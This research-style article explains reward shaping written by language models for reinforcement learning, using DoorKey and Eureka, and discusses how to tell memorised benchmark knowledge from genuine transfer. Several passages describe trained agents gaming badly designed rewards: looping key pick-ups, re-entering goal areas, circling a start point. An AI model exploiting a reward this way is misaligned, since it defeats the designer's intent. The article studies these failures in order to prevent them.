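# Whether reward shaping by language models works on tasks the model has never seen, and how to test it

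## What is reward shaping by a language model, and when does the model already know the task?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. Reward shaping adds small intermediate rewards, so that the program gets feedback long before it first completes the task. Good intermediate rewards are hard to write, and since about 2023 researchers have been using language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text and code, to write them. Many of these experiments use public benchmarks whose source code, documentation and worked solutions have been on the web for years. When a language model writes a good reward for such a task, it may be repeating something from its training data, or it may have worked the reward out from the description, as it would have to for a new task.

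### How an agent learns, and why sparse rewards slow it down

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* learns by acting in an *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state*. The agent takes an *action*, which leads to a new state, and receives a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over an episode. Later rewards count for less in this total, because a reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is usually just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 now.

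DoorKey, a small grid world in the MiniGrid collection, is a common test. A wall with a locked door divides a square room. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock the door and walk to a green goal square on the other side. The Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Door Key*, lists seven actions (turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle, done) and one reward, for reaching the goal. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), or 0 if the agent runs out of time.

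This is a *sparse reward*, meaning the agent receives nothing until it completes the task. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it has to complete the whole sequence once by chance before it has anything to learn from. An episode in which it carried the key as far as the door scores 0, the same as an episode in which it turned on the spot. When the agent does succeed, it must then work out which of its many actions deserve the credit, a problem Müller and Kudenko (2026) also point out in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*.

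A standard algorithm can fail even on a grid this small. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained agents on an 8-by-8 DoorKey with up to 640 steps per episode. With the task's own reward and γ = 0.99, the agent took 2.95 million steps to settle on a good policy. With γ = 0.995, it never settled on one, and its episodes still averaged about 635 steps at the end of training.

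### Potential-based shaping

Shaping replaces the task's reward R with R + F, where F is the added part. The obvious choice for DoorKey is a bonus at each milestone. For example, *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) gives 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.4 for unlocking the door, with much smaller rewards for moving towards the next target.

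A bonus like this can go wrong if the program gives it every time. Suppose each pick-up earns a flat 0.2. The agent can then pick up the key, drop it and pick it up again endlessly. Each cycle takes two steps, so at γ = 0.99 the loop is worth 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.99²), or about 10, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1. A limit of 640 steps hardly lowers the loop's value. The best policy for the shaped task is therefore to stay beside the key and leave the door shut. The Farama page marks "drop" as unused in DoorKey, since the solution doesn't need it, but EnvPool, a library that runs the same environments, lists dropping an object among the standard actions. *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, a 2021 paper, rules out this loop by requiring that no DoorKey reward give a positive total for picking up and dropping a key that has not yet opened the door.

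Trained agents do find such loops. *OVRL-V2* (2023) describes a navigation agent that earned a bonus for turning to face its goal once it was close. The agent learned to enter the goal area, turn, leave and enter again. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), retell an older case from 1998 involving a simulated bicycle. The designers rewarded the rider for heading towards the goal but forgot to penalise heading away from it, so the bicycle circled near the start.

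The standard repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They attach a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state s. A step from s to s′ then earns the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The shaping reward F is roughly the change in the potential Φ, so it rewards progress and penalizes going back. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever numbers the designer picks for Φ. They also proved that a shaping reward of any other form can make a bad policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

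To prove this, let Q(s, a) be the highest expected return after taking action a in state s. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines Q and rearranging gives the corresponding equation for the shaped task, with Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q. Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, the action that ranked highest before shaping still ranks highest.

In DoorKey with γ = 0.99, the potential could be 0 while the agent has no key, 0.5 while it carries the key and 0.8 once the door is open.

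| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk without the key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up the key | 0 | 0.5 | +0.495 |
| Walk with the key | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.005 |
| Drop the key | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Open the door | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.292 |
| Walk with the door open | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.008 |
| Reach the goal (episode ends) | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

Picking up the key gives a reward of 0.495. Dropping it at the next step gives a penalty of 0.5, which one step of discounting reduces to 0.495, so the two sum to zero. The sum is still zero if the agent carries the key for a while before dropping it, because each step with the key adds a small penalty.

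The last row of the table gives the goal a potential of 0, even though the goal is the best state, because a nonzero potential at the end of an episode can change which ending is best. Grześ (2017) explains why in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. Over an episode of N steps, the intermediate potentials cancel in pairs, so the shaped return equals the original return plus γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent's actions can't change the starting potential Φ(s₀), but the final potential Φ(s_N) depends on where the agent ends up. In Grześ's example, one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. If γ = 0.99 and the previous state has a potential of 0, the shaped reward on the last step is 109.9 for the first ending and 990 for the second. Setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode removes the problem. This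 applies to episodes that run out of time too, so in DoorKey the state in which time runs out needs a potential of zero, though the same state can keep its ordinary potential in an episode that continues.

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy, but not that the agent learns it faster. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the benefit depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the size of the task's own reward. The DoorKey numbers above show one way this can matter. Shaping subtracts 0.8 at the final step, and with 640 steps allowed, the task's reward is below 0.8 for any success after step 142. The final step of a slow success therefore has a negative total reward, which is a poor training signal for an agent that has only just found the goal, even though the theorem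 still holds. In a starker case, Forbes and colleagues converted an exploration bonus into potential-based form in two ways, both of which preserve the best policy. At γ = 0.995, one version converged in under 1.7 million steps and the other did not converge.

### Four ways for a language model to supply the reward

**Reward code.** The model receives a sentence describing the goal and a description of the environment's variables, and it returns a program that computes a reward at every step. In Text2Reward, by Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), the description takes the form of Python classes, with helper functions and sometimes an example from another task; Eureka also has the model write code and refine it. For DoorKey the output might look like this (an invented example):

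```python
def reward(state):
    if state.at_goal:
        return 1.0
    if state.door_open:
        return 0.5
    if state.carrying_key:
        return 0.2
    return 0.0
```

The code is badly wrong, though it looks sensible. It gives a reward of 0.5 at every step with the door open, so an agent that opens the door within 20 steps and then stands still collects more than 40 by the end of a 640-step episode. Walking to the goal adds 1 and stops the door reward. Free-form code lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping unless someone builds it in.

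In preference-based shaping, the language model compares situations and a second, smaller network learns the reward from its answers. Müller and Kudenko (2026) give a vision language model two images from the agent's own experience and a sentence stating the goal. The model labels the first image as better, the second as better, or neither as preferred. The smaller network gives each image a score r, and training fits the scores to these labels, using exp(rᵢ) ÷ (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) as the probability of preferring image i to image j. The scaled score is the potential. Müller and Kudenko keep it below 0.9 so that reaching the goal, which gives a reward of 1, always earns a positive reward after shaping. Motif also learns a reward from a language model's preferences, but doesn't use the potential-based form.

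A language model can shape rewards by suggesting goals. Given a text description of what the agent can currently see or do, the model lists sensible things to try next, such as "pick up the key". A separate program checks whether the agent has done one of them and, if so, gives it a reward. The model doesn't have to produce a reward value or a complete route. ELLM works along these lines.

**Plans.** The model receives the whole task and returns an ordered list of steps, which a program turns into a shaping function. Before language models, Ng and colleagues tested this idea in a grid world where the agent collects numbered flags in order, using a hand-written potential that rose with each flag. In *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had language models write the list.

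Bhambri and colleagues gave language models a prompt for a 5-by-5 DoorKey maze containing the mission, the available actions, the inner 3-by-3 squares as three rows of words, and the direction the agent is facing. They asked for the full sequence of moves. The maze can be solved in eleven moves, but none of the four models they tried (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku and Llama 3 8B, all far weaker than current ones) produced a working sequence. They then added a verifier, a program that checks each move against the rules. In one exchange, the model answered "pickup key" while the agent was facing the wrong way. The verifier rejected the move and listed the possible ones, and the model turned right instead. With this help, GPT-3.5 solved the maze in about 15 moves on average, but the other three models still failed.

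The method turns a finished plan into a potential by giving extra value to the state-action pairs in the plan. Agents trained with this shaping learned DoorKey much faster than agents without it. The gain was smaller in a room with lava to avoid. There was almost no gain in an empty room, as one would expect when the agent has little to discover.

For three longer tasks (a household errand, a Mario-like level and a Minecraft-like crafting chain), the plan lists sub-goals instead of single moves, and the potential is the number of sub-goals met so far. This was easier for the models, and Claude Haiku listed all the sub-goals in each task with no verifier. Shaping with even one correct sub-goal beat no shaping, whereas an incomplete list of single moves did not help. Bhambri and colleagues define this shaping as Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without γ. If the agent could undo a sub-goal, say by dropping a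 key worth 1, then at their discount of 0.99 a pick-up and a drop would earn 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the agent could again gain a little reward by looping. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) also leaves γ out of its MiniGrid shaping, but it counts objects the agent has picked up *at least once*, so dropping the key and picking it up again doesn't change the count.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model to break the task into sub-goals and rate the agent's progress on the current one, g, from 0 to 1. The rating serves as the potential Φ(s, g). They argue that wrong ratings can slow the agent down but cannot mislead it in the end, because any potential leaves the best policy unchanged. This argument seems to have a gap, because their shaping term, γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), uses the old sub-goal in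 both places even when the agent moves on to a new one. When the agent finishes "get the key", the term adds a rating near 1, but the next step subtracts only the rating on "open the door", which may be 0.1. The agent keeps the difference as a flat bonus. Using the new sub-goal in the first term would make the ratings cancel again.

Plans and suggested goals also need a program that detects when the agent has done what the words describe. Someone usually writes that program by hand, which brings human knowledge of the task into a method that looks automatic. In a trial run on a 6-by-6 DoorKey, Hounwanou and colleagues found that the words in the model's plans did not match the ones their checking program was written to recognise.

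### The memorised-task confound

All four approaches draw on what the language model learned from its training data, so a method may succeed only because the model already knows the test environment. This possibility is the *memorised-task confound*. Bhambri and colleagues suggest in their introduction that having a language model write the reward function directly may be feasible only where the training data contained enough background about the task.

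"Knows the environment" can mean several things, and DoorKey has examples of each.

The most specific source of prior knowledge is published reward code. Papers from 2021 and 2023 describe DoorKey or MiniGrid rewards based on picking up keys and opening doors, and the potential in the table above closely resembles them. If a language model proposes the same scheme, we can't tell from its answer alone whether it worked the scheme out or repeated what it saw in training. Xie and colleagues removed each task's expert-written reward from the examples they showed the model, but those rewards are in the benchmarks' public code, so the model may still have seen them in training.

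The environment's documentation page states what each action does, when an episode ends, and how the reward depends on the number of steps, so a model may also know these rules.

A model may also know the solution strategy, which is the order in which to do things. In DoorKey, the official mission text gives the strategy: "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". Bhambri and colleagues put that sentence in their prompt, but their models still failed because the strategy does not specify when to turn left in a particular maze. A model can therefore know one of these things about a task and still be unable to use it.

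The last kind of knowledge is general facts, such as that keys open doors, lava is dangerous and planks come from wood. A model can learn these without seeing any benchmark.

Whether this prior knowledge is a confound depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is only that a language model's reward helps an agent learn DoorKey faster, the source of the reward does not matter. If the claim is that language models can write rewards for tasks they have never seen, then remembered reward code, rules or strategies undermine it, because the model would have none of these for a new task. General facts do not undermine this claim. Applying everyday knowledge to unfamiliar tasks is most of what people hope for from the method, and Bhambri and colleagues describe language models as sources of approximate common sense for this purpose. Common sense becomes a confound only for a stronger claim,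 such as that a model can work out how an environment behaves without relying on the names of its objects. An environment where keys open doors cannot test that claim, because the model could guess the rule from the names.

It also matters whether the model gets its knowledge of the task from the prompt or from memory. For their longer tasks, Bhambri and colleagues supply a formal description that lists what each action requires and what it changes. The model can read the rules there instead of recalling them, and someone with a brand-new task could write the same kind of description. Rules in the prompt are therefore part of the method, and the confound is whatever the model adds from memory. But the prompt can also lead the model to recall what it already knows, because the formal descriptions have the names "Mario" and "minecraft" at the top.

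### Unseen by whom?

When a paper tests on "unseen" tasks, the tasks may be new to the language model or new to the agent, because the two learn separately. The language model learned from text and code up to its *knowledge cut-off*, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The agent usually starts from scratch and learns from its own steps in the environment.

In MiniGrid, a layout can be new to the trained agent even when the task is familiar to the language model. Each random seed puts the key, the wall and the door in different places. If an agent is trained on some seeds and tested on others, it has not seen the test layouts, and a good score shows that it learned more than one route through one maze. But the mission, the rules and the published rewards are the same for every layout, so a reward that the language model has memorised will work on all of them.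 The word "novel" can be just as misleading. The novel behaviours in Text2Reward are new goals for two stock simulated robots, and a language model may already have learned a good deal about the robots.

Transfer here means using general knowledge to work out a reward for a task that was not in the language model's training data. A test of transfer therefore requires a task the language model has not seen, even if the agent has practised it. Suppose someone writes a new maze game after the model's cut-off and keeps it private. The agent can practise on that game for millions of steps and be tested in the same maze. The test is still valid because it evaluates the reward written by the language model, which has never seen the game.

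## How could memory pass for skill, and how can it be detected?

A language model may remember a public benchmark, a concern that doesn't arise with a private maze game, and often the only evidence available is a final score. Suppose an agent trained on a language model's reward reaches the DoorKey goal in 95% of episodes. That score measures the agent's performance rather than the language model's skill, and at least five things could have raised it.

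| Source of success | What it would mean in DoorKey | Comparison that helps to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The model reproduces a key-and-door reward from its training data | The same request for a task with no published reward |
| Transfer | The model reasons from general facts about keys and doors | None directly; it is what remains after the other four |
| Information in the prompt | The description already explains what the key and each action do | A shorter description |
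| Reward search | The experimenters train agents on many candidate rewards and keep the best | A one-shot reward, which the model writes once with no feedback |
| Learning algorithm | The agent would have solved the maze anyway | Training on the task's own reward |

Reward search can find a reward that works even when the model knows nothing useful. Suppose only one in ten of the model's rewards works. If the experimenters train an agent on each of 16 candidates, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. They then choose the reward whose agent scores best on the *success measure*, an independent score for judging the trained agents. If they also give the scores to the model for another round, later rewards can fit the environment well even if the model neither remembered nor understood it at the start.

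The learning algorithm can also master a task without shaping. Forbes and colleagues trained an unshaped agent on DoorKey, and it needed just under 3 million steps. If a shaped agent has mastered the same maze after 5 million, we can't tell from that whether the shaping had any effect. The agent's learning speed might show an effect, but a final score doesn't measure speed.

These sources also interact. A hint in the prompt may help only a model that already knows the game, and a round of search may turn a half-remembered reward into a good one. The drop in score after removing one source therefore doesn't measure that source's share.

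### Random rewards that improved a model's mathematics

A result from a related field, where the language model is itself the agent, shows how badly a score can mislead. The model answers mathematics problems, a program checks each final answer, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Normally a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. In 2025 Shao and colleagues replaced this reward with random numbers, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, still improved on standard benchmarks. Taken at face value, this means that such training hardly needs a correct reward.

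Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the experiment on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Random rewards again raised Qwen's accuracy, but they did little for the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, or lowered it. The researchers suspected that Qwen had already seen the test problems, so they gave each model the first 60% of every problem and let it continue. Qwen reproduced the remaining 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the problems from the partial question. Llama's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%.

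On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2%. Its completion rate also fell between two years of AIME, an American school competition, from 20% of the 2024 problems to none of the 2025 problems.

Part of the apparent improvement came from the model getting used to the chat format, not from memory or skill. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen scored 72.2% on MATH-500 when they gave it the bare question and 50.6% when they wrapped the question in the official chat format. Training that starts from the lower score can gain about 20 points this way.

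To find out what remained without memorised answers, they needed problems that did not exist when Alibaba released Qwen2.5. Their generator, RandomCalculation, starts from the integers 0 to 100 and the fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It joins two short expressions with a random arithmetic sign, then joins the results again, up to 20 operations, and they kept 1,000 problems of each length. The answers run to many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would nearly always be 0, which is the sparse-reward problem again. They used a graded reward instead:

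r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the true answer and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 100, an answer that is off by 0.5 scores about 0.75.

With this correct reward, Qwen improved steadily and overtook the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced only a small gain on 5-step problems, which mostly disappeared on 10-step problems. Wu and colleagues attributed this gain to the model learning the answer format. When they rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones, performance collapsed.

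One suggested explanation for how random rewards could bring out a memorised answer is that the training algorithm limits how far one update can move the probability of a token (a word or part of a word), here to about 20% either way. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the upper limit never applies, and random updates raise the probability more than they lower it. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Both can be reached, so the increases and decreases roughly cancel. Random rewards would then strengthen tokens that already had a high probability, and on a memorised test those often give the right answer. Researchers dispute this mechanism. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change the model's entropy, meaning how widely it spreads its choices.

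RandomCalculation is newer than MATH-500, but it also tests a different kind of problem, which weakens the comparison. It uses long arithmetic with a graded reward, whereas MATH-500 uses worded problems with a yes-or-no reward. A model that is good at worded problems and poor at ten-step arithmetic might show the same pattern without having memorised anything.

### Familiar tasks without memorised answers

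Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team, argue in *Mirage or Method?* that random rewards help wherever the model is already good at the task, whether or not it has seen the test. They call this existing ability *model-task alignment* and measure it by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

The main evidence comes from KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark designed to depend little on background knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama 3.1 8B could complete any of the truncated problems from its Operation section, yet training with random rewards raised Qwen's score there from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. Random rewards mostly failed where a model was weak. For example, Llama's score on MATH-500 fell from 32.5% to 26.8%.

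So the effect doesn't seem to require memorised test answers, but it's still unclear how much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 came from them. On Operation, a reward for answer format alone lifted Qwen to 37.2%, so perhaps ten of the 26 points came from formatting. A model that has memorised a test will also have a high pass@k on it, so pass@k can't separate ability from memory without a contamination check, and the check here detects only word-for-word copies.

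*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic, where leaked answers can't be the whole explanation. It compared two versions of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and one from shortly after its developers switched to more task-focused data. Both trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9, so the gain depended partly on the state of the model being trained.

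They then replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept a general instruction to solve a maths problem, but contained no problem, the best of 32 training runs ended at 68.5%, up from 20.5%. With random tokens alone, no run passed 23% at any evaluation. Picking the best run uses the success measure, much as reward search does, but both conditions had 32 runs, so the difference came from the instruction.

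In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorization inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As training with wrong rewards went on, the model assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the text as a whole. Copying activity from the trained model's middle layers into the original model recovered much of the improvement. Llama showed neither effect. These results support the memory account for MATH-500, but the researchers counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of the conclusion. They also studied MinervaMath as a contaminated set, partly because its scores changed so much, although Qwen had completed only 0.37% of its problems in the 60% test.

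I would call the MATH-500 evidence strong and the general explanation unsettled.

In the *Mirage or Method?* experiments, random reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by 16.7 points. Nobody in the dispute holds that the random reward taught Qwen mathematics, but someone who saw only the gain would have credited the reward. A DoorKey score could lead to a similar mistake. The cases differ because anything the language model remembers can reach a DoorKey agent only through the reward.

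### Testing a reward writer for memory

The completion test also works on reward code. An experimenter shows the model the first 60% of a benchmark's published reward function and checks whether it reproduces the rest. Code is more predictable than prose, so the model will sometimes match lines it has never seen. For example, after a line that rewards picking up the key, many programmers would write one that rewards opening the door. Arbitrary details are better evidence of memory. The 0.9 in DoorKey's own reward doesn't follow from anything about keys or doors, so a model that supplies it unprompted has probably seen it.

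Failure to complete the code proves much less. Wu and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of truncated MATH-500 problems. The version trained further as an assistant completed only 7.4%, but still answered 24.8% of the truncated problems correctly. Some of those answers may be guesses or inferences, but the gap suggests that a model can lose a problem's exact wording and keep something useful. For rewards, the useful part is the scheme, which the model can write in any wording.

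Another check compares the model's reward with the published one. It has to use the first reward the model writes, because after a few rounds of search the code also reflects the scores. A near-copy with the same odd constants suggests recall, but a reward that looks different is only weak evidence against it, since adding a potential-based term, for instance, can turn a remembered scheme into quite different numbers. Similar rewards can also arise without recall, because two programmers working independently may both reward the key, then the door, then the goal.

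Release dates offer a third kind of evidence. If a benchmark came out between the knowledge cut-offs of two models and only the newer model writes a good reward for it, the newer model may have been trained on the benchmark, or it may just be better at programming. Testing both models on an unpublished task of similar difficulty helps separate these explanations, because memory should make the newer model's lead larger on the published task. But a benchmark released after the cut-off can still be a new version of an old game. The case for Eureka rests partly on a cut-off date and partly on a comparison with human-written rewards, and both arguments have these limits.

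### Does a name-only prompt reveal memory?

An experimenter can also give the model only the task's name. If it answers with the right variables, actions and rules, it knows the task. In *LLM-Explorer*, Hao, Song and colleagues (2025) infer from a poor result that the model doesn't know the task. In their method, a language model (GPT-4o mini in the main experiments) reads a sample of the agent's recent actions and its total reward, then sets how likely the agent is to try each action when it explores. They tested this method, which doesn't shape rewards, on old Atari video games and simulated robots.

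In an appendix, the researchers ask whether the model understands the games or has memorised which actions work. Their usual prompt describes the game and, they say, leaves out its name. Performance fell when they gave the name instead of the description. They argue that a model relying on memory would have done better with the name, because the name would make the game easier to recognise.

The scores below put random play at 0% and average human play at 100%.

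| Game | Standard algorithm (DQN) | With name only | With full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.26% | 0.38% | 0.59% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.56% | 1.89% | 2.75% |

The name-only prompt still beat the standard algorithm in both games. This advantage may come partly from the name and partly from the action samples, which stayed in the prompt. The differences are also unreliable because each condition had only three runs and the scores were so low.

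A larger problem is that the descriptions identify the games. The prompts that Hao and colleagues published name Ms. Pacman, Qbert and James Bond. Others would be recognisable even without a name. The Breakout prompt, for example, describes a paddle, a ball and coloured bricks, with 7 points for red and orange, 4 for yellow and green, and 1 for aqua and blue. Such a description can trigger recognition as well as a title can, and perhaps better, because it gives the model more details to match against what it has read. The experiment therefore compares two prompts that could both lead the model to recall the game.

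The name-only prompt also omits the numbered list of actions. The model has to give a probability for each number, and Alien has 18 of them. Even a model that remembered the best strategy would have trouble expressing it without knowing which number means "move up and fire". So we would expect performance to drop whether the model understands the game or remembers it.

Hao and colleagues add that their method works on Ms. Pac-Man, which has no obvious ready-made strategy, but a model could benefit from memory without recalling a complete strategy. Knowing that power pellets make the ghosts edible would help, for example, though their description of the game also includes that fact. A fairer test would keep the action list in every prompt and vary the name and the rest of the description separately. Even without the name, the model might still recognise the game. Some models have identified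 MiniGrid after researchers relabelled its objects.

### Near-duplicates in the training data

The most direct way to detect memory is to search the training data, which is possible only when developers publish it. Even then, an exact-match search can miss *semantic duplicates*, which are training examples that share a test item's underlying problem but not its wording. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched for these. In one pair, both programs flatten a nested list, but one uses a stack and the other calls itself repeatedly. They share little text, yet a model that has learned one has learned what the test requires.

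Researchers searched all the later-stage training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and a 1% sample of its initial training data. They converted each passage into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together, and used language models to check whether the closest matches were real duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems they tested from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Of the standard filters that developers use to remove test items, the best single filter caught only 6.5% of these pairs.

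The 76% figure depends on how accurate the judges are. In a hand-checked sample, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates, which could produce several false matches per problem when each problem has 100 candidates. Spiesberger and colleagues had a second, stronger model recheck the flagged pairs. The figure could also be too low, because the first judge missed 30% of one class of real CodeForces duplicates and the search left out 99% of the initial training data.

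Semantic duplicates also affect scores. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the other half, which had no duplicates in the added data. Accuracy did not rise on a similar benchmark, but this was a weak comparison because Olmo 3 scored near chance on it. The researchers call this pattern *shallow generalization*. In a separate experiment, they mixed in duplicates at roughly the rate they had estimated for real training data, four per 10,000 examples for each duplicated item. Accuracy on the half without duplicates ended 10 to 11 points above that of a model trained without any. In one exception to the pattern, duplicates of MBPP problems also raised accuracy on a different programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%.

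In reward design, recall can be hard to distinguish from transfer. For example, a robot in a new game might have to fetch a keycard, open a lift and ride to the roof. A search for "DoorKey" would not find this game, and no published reward would match its reward word for word. Yet a model that has read many key-and-door rewards could reuse the same three milestones. That would be real generalization, but only to a closely related task, and it would be little evidence that the model could design rewards for a game with an unfamiliar structure.

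### Statistical detectors

Some detectors need neither the training data nor a published reward to compare with. Older ones flag text that the model finds unusually probable, which memorised text often is because ordinary training raises the probability of the text a model sees. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this fails for reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers rather than training the model to reproduce a given text, and so leaves no such trace. When the researchers deliberately included test problems in reinforcement learning, the existing detectors did little better than guessing.

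An alternative method, Self-Critique, prompts the model for an answer and then for a different solution. It compares how uncertain the model is at each step of the two answers. If the patterns are nearly the same, the model may be repeating reasoning that was rewarded in training. The method improved detection considerably, but a model can also repeat itself because a problem has only one sensible solution, as many simple reward-design tasks do.

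*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the model's internal activity, so its method can't be used on models that outsiders can access only through a company's service. For one model, LIMR, the detector ranked a contaminated problem above a clean one 80% of the time. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, it caught 46% of the contaminated problems. Each model's test had only 30 problems of each kind, so a 5% false-alarm rate means one or two clean problems wrongly flagged. The clean problems all came from AIME 2026 and the contaminated ones from each model's own training set, so the detector may partly have picked up differences between the sources.

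Even if those figures are taken at face value, a negative result is only weak evidence that there is no memory. If memory and no memory seem equally likely before the test, a positive result raises the probability of memory to 0.46 ÷ (0.46 + 0.05), or 90%, while a negative result lowers it only to 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.95), or 36%. Adding more tests provides limited help because several of them look for matching text and so miss the same near-duplicates. Using a new task makes the search for memory unnecessary, as long as it isn't an old task in different words.

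## Do the successes on well-known benchmarks depend on memory?

The results that made the method popular come from public benchmarks. The best known are from Eureka, a 2023 system that writes rewards for simulated robots. Its developers argued that GPT-4 was unlikely to have memorised the rewards, because the benchmarks were too new and the rewards looked too different from human ones.

### How Eureka works

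Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, gave GPT-4 a short task description and part of the simulator's source code. For the Humanoid task, the description is "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible". A script cuts the code down to the lines that compute the agent's observations, so GPT-4 sees the names of the variables but not the expert's reward function. The system then works in rounds:

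1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. An agent trains on each one, and the success measure picks the best.
3. A program describes the best agent's training in text, listing the value of each part of the reward, and of the success measure, at intervals during training.
4. GPT-4 reads this summary alongside the winning code and writes 16 new versions.

After five rounds, the system keeps the best reward it has found. Ma and colleagues ran this search five times per task with 16 candidate rewards per round, for a total of 400 candidates per task (5 × 5 × 16).

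In one task, the Shadow Hand, a simulated five-fingered hand, has to turn an object to one target orientation after another. In one search, GPT-4's first reward depended only on how close the object was to the target orientation, and the agent's best score was 9.29 successes in a row. Given the training summary, GPT-4 added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, and the score rose to 10.43.

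Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks: nine from Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's robot simulator, and 20 from Bi-DexHands, a set of tasks for a pair of Shadow Hands. They report that Eureka outperformed the expert-written rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since the detailed results show that Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 of the 29 tasks, or 83% (all nine from Isaac Gym and 15 from Bi-DexHands). They also compared one expert reward per task with the best of 400 Eureka candidates, but they used learning settings tuned for the expert rewards, which should have favoured the experts.

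With the weaker GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, performance fell, but the rewards still matched or beat the expert ones on most Isaac tasks. The search can apparently make up for a weaker model. This result is little help in judging the role of memory, because GPT-3.5 was trained on text from about the same period, which could have included the same code.

### Were the benchmarks too new to remember?

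Ma and colleagues argue that GPT-4 is unlikely to have been trained on much text about either benchmark, because both came out around or after GPT-4's knowledge cut-off of September 2021. The argument is stronger for Bi-DexHands, which appeared in 2022, than for Isaac Gym, whose paper appeared in August 2021.

A bigger weakness is that several of the Isaac tasks are new versions of old ones.

| Isaac Gym task | Older public version | Reward in the older version |
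|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | OpenAI Gym, 2016 | 1 for each step the pole stays up |
| Ant | OpenAI Gym, 2016 | Forward speed, plus a bonus for not falling, minus a cost for effort |
| Humanoid | OpenAI Gym, 2016 | The same formula as Ant |
| Shadow Hand | OpenAI's robotics tasks, 2018 | Closeness to the target orientation, or a plain success signal |

One of Eureka's published Humanoid rewards contains names that GPT-4 may have remembered from existing code. GPT-4 wrote this reward as its first attempt in a side experiment where a person's comments replaced the training summary. The function rewards forward speed and penalizes energy use, much like the 2016 formula. Its inputs also include `heading_weight`, `death_cost` and `joints_at_limit_cost_scale`, which look like the settings of an existing, hand-tuned reward function. None of these names appears in the published prompts or the published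 extract of the Humanoid code, and Ma and colleagues don't explain where they came from. The experiment may have used a different prompt that included the names, which would have given GPT-4 part of the expert's design. Otherwise, GPT-4 probably recalled them.

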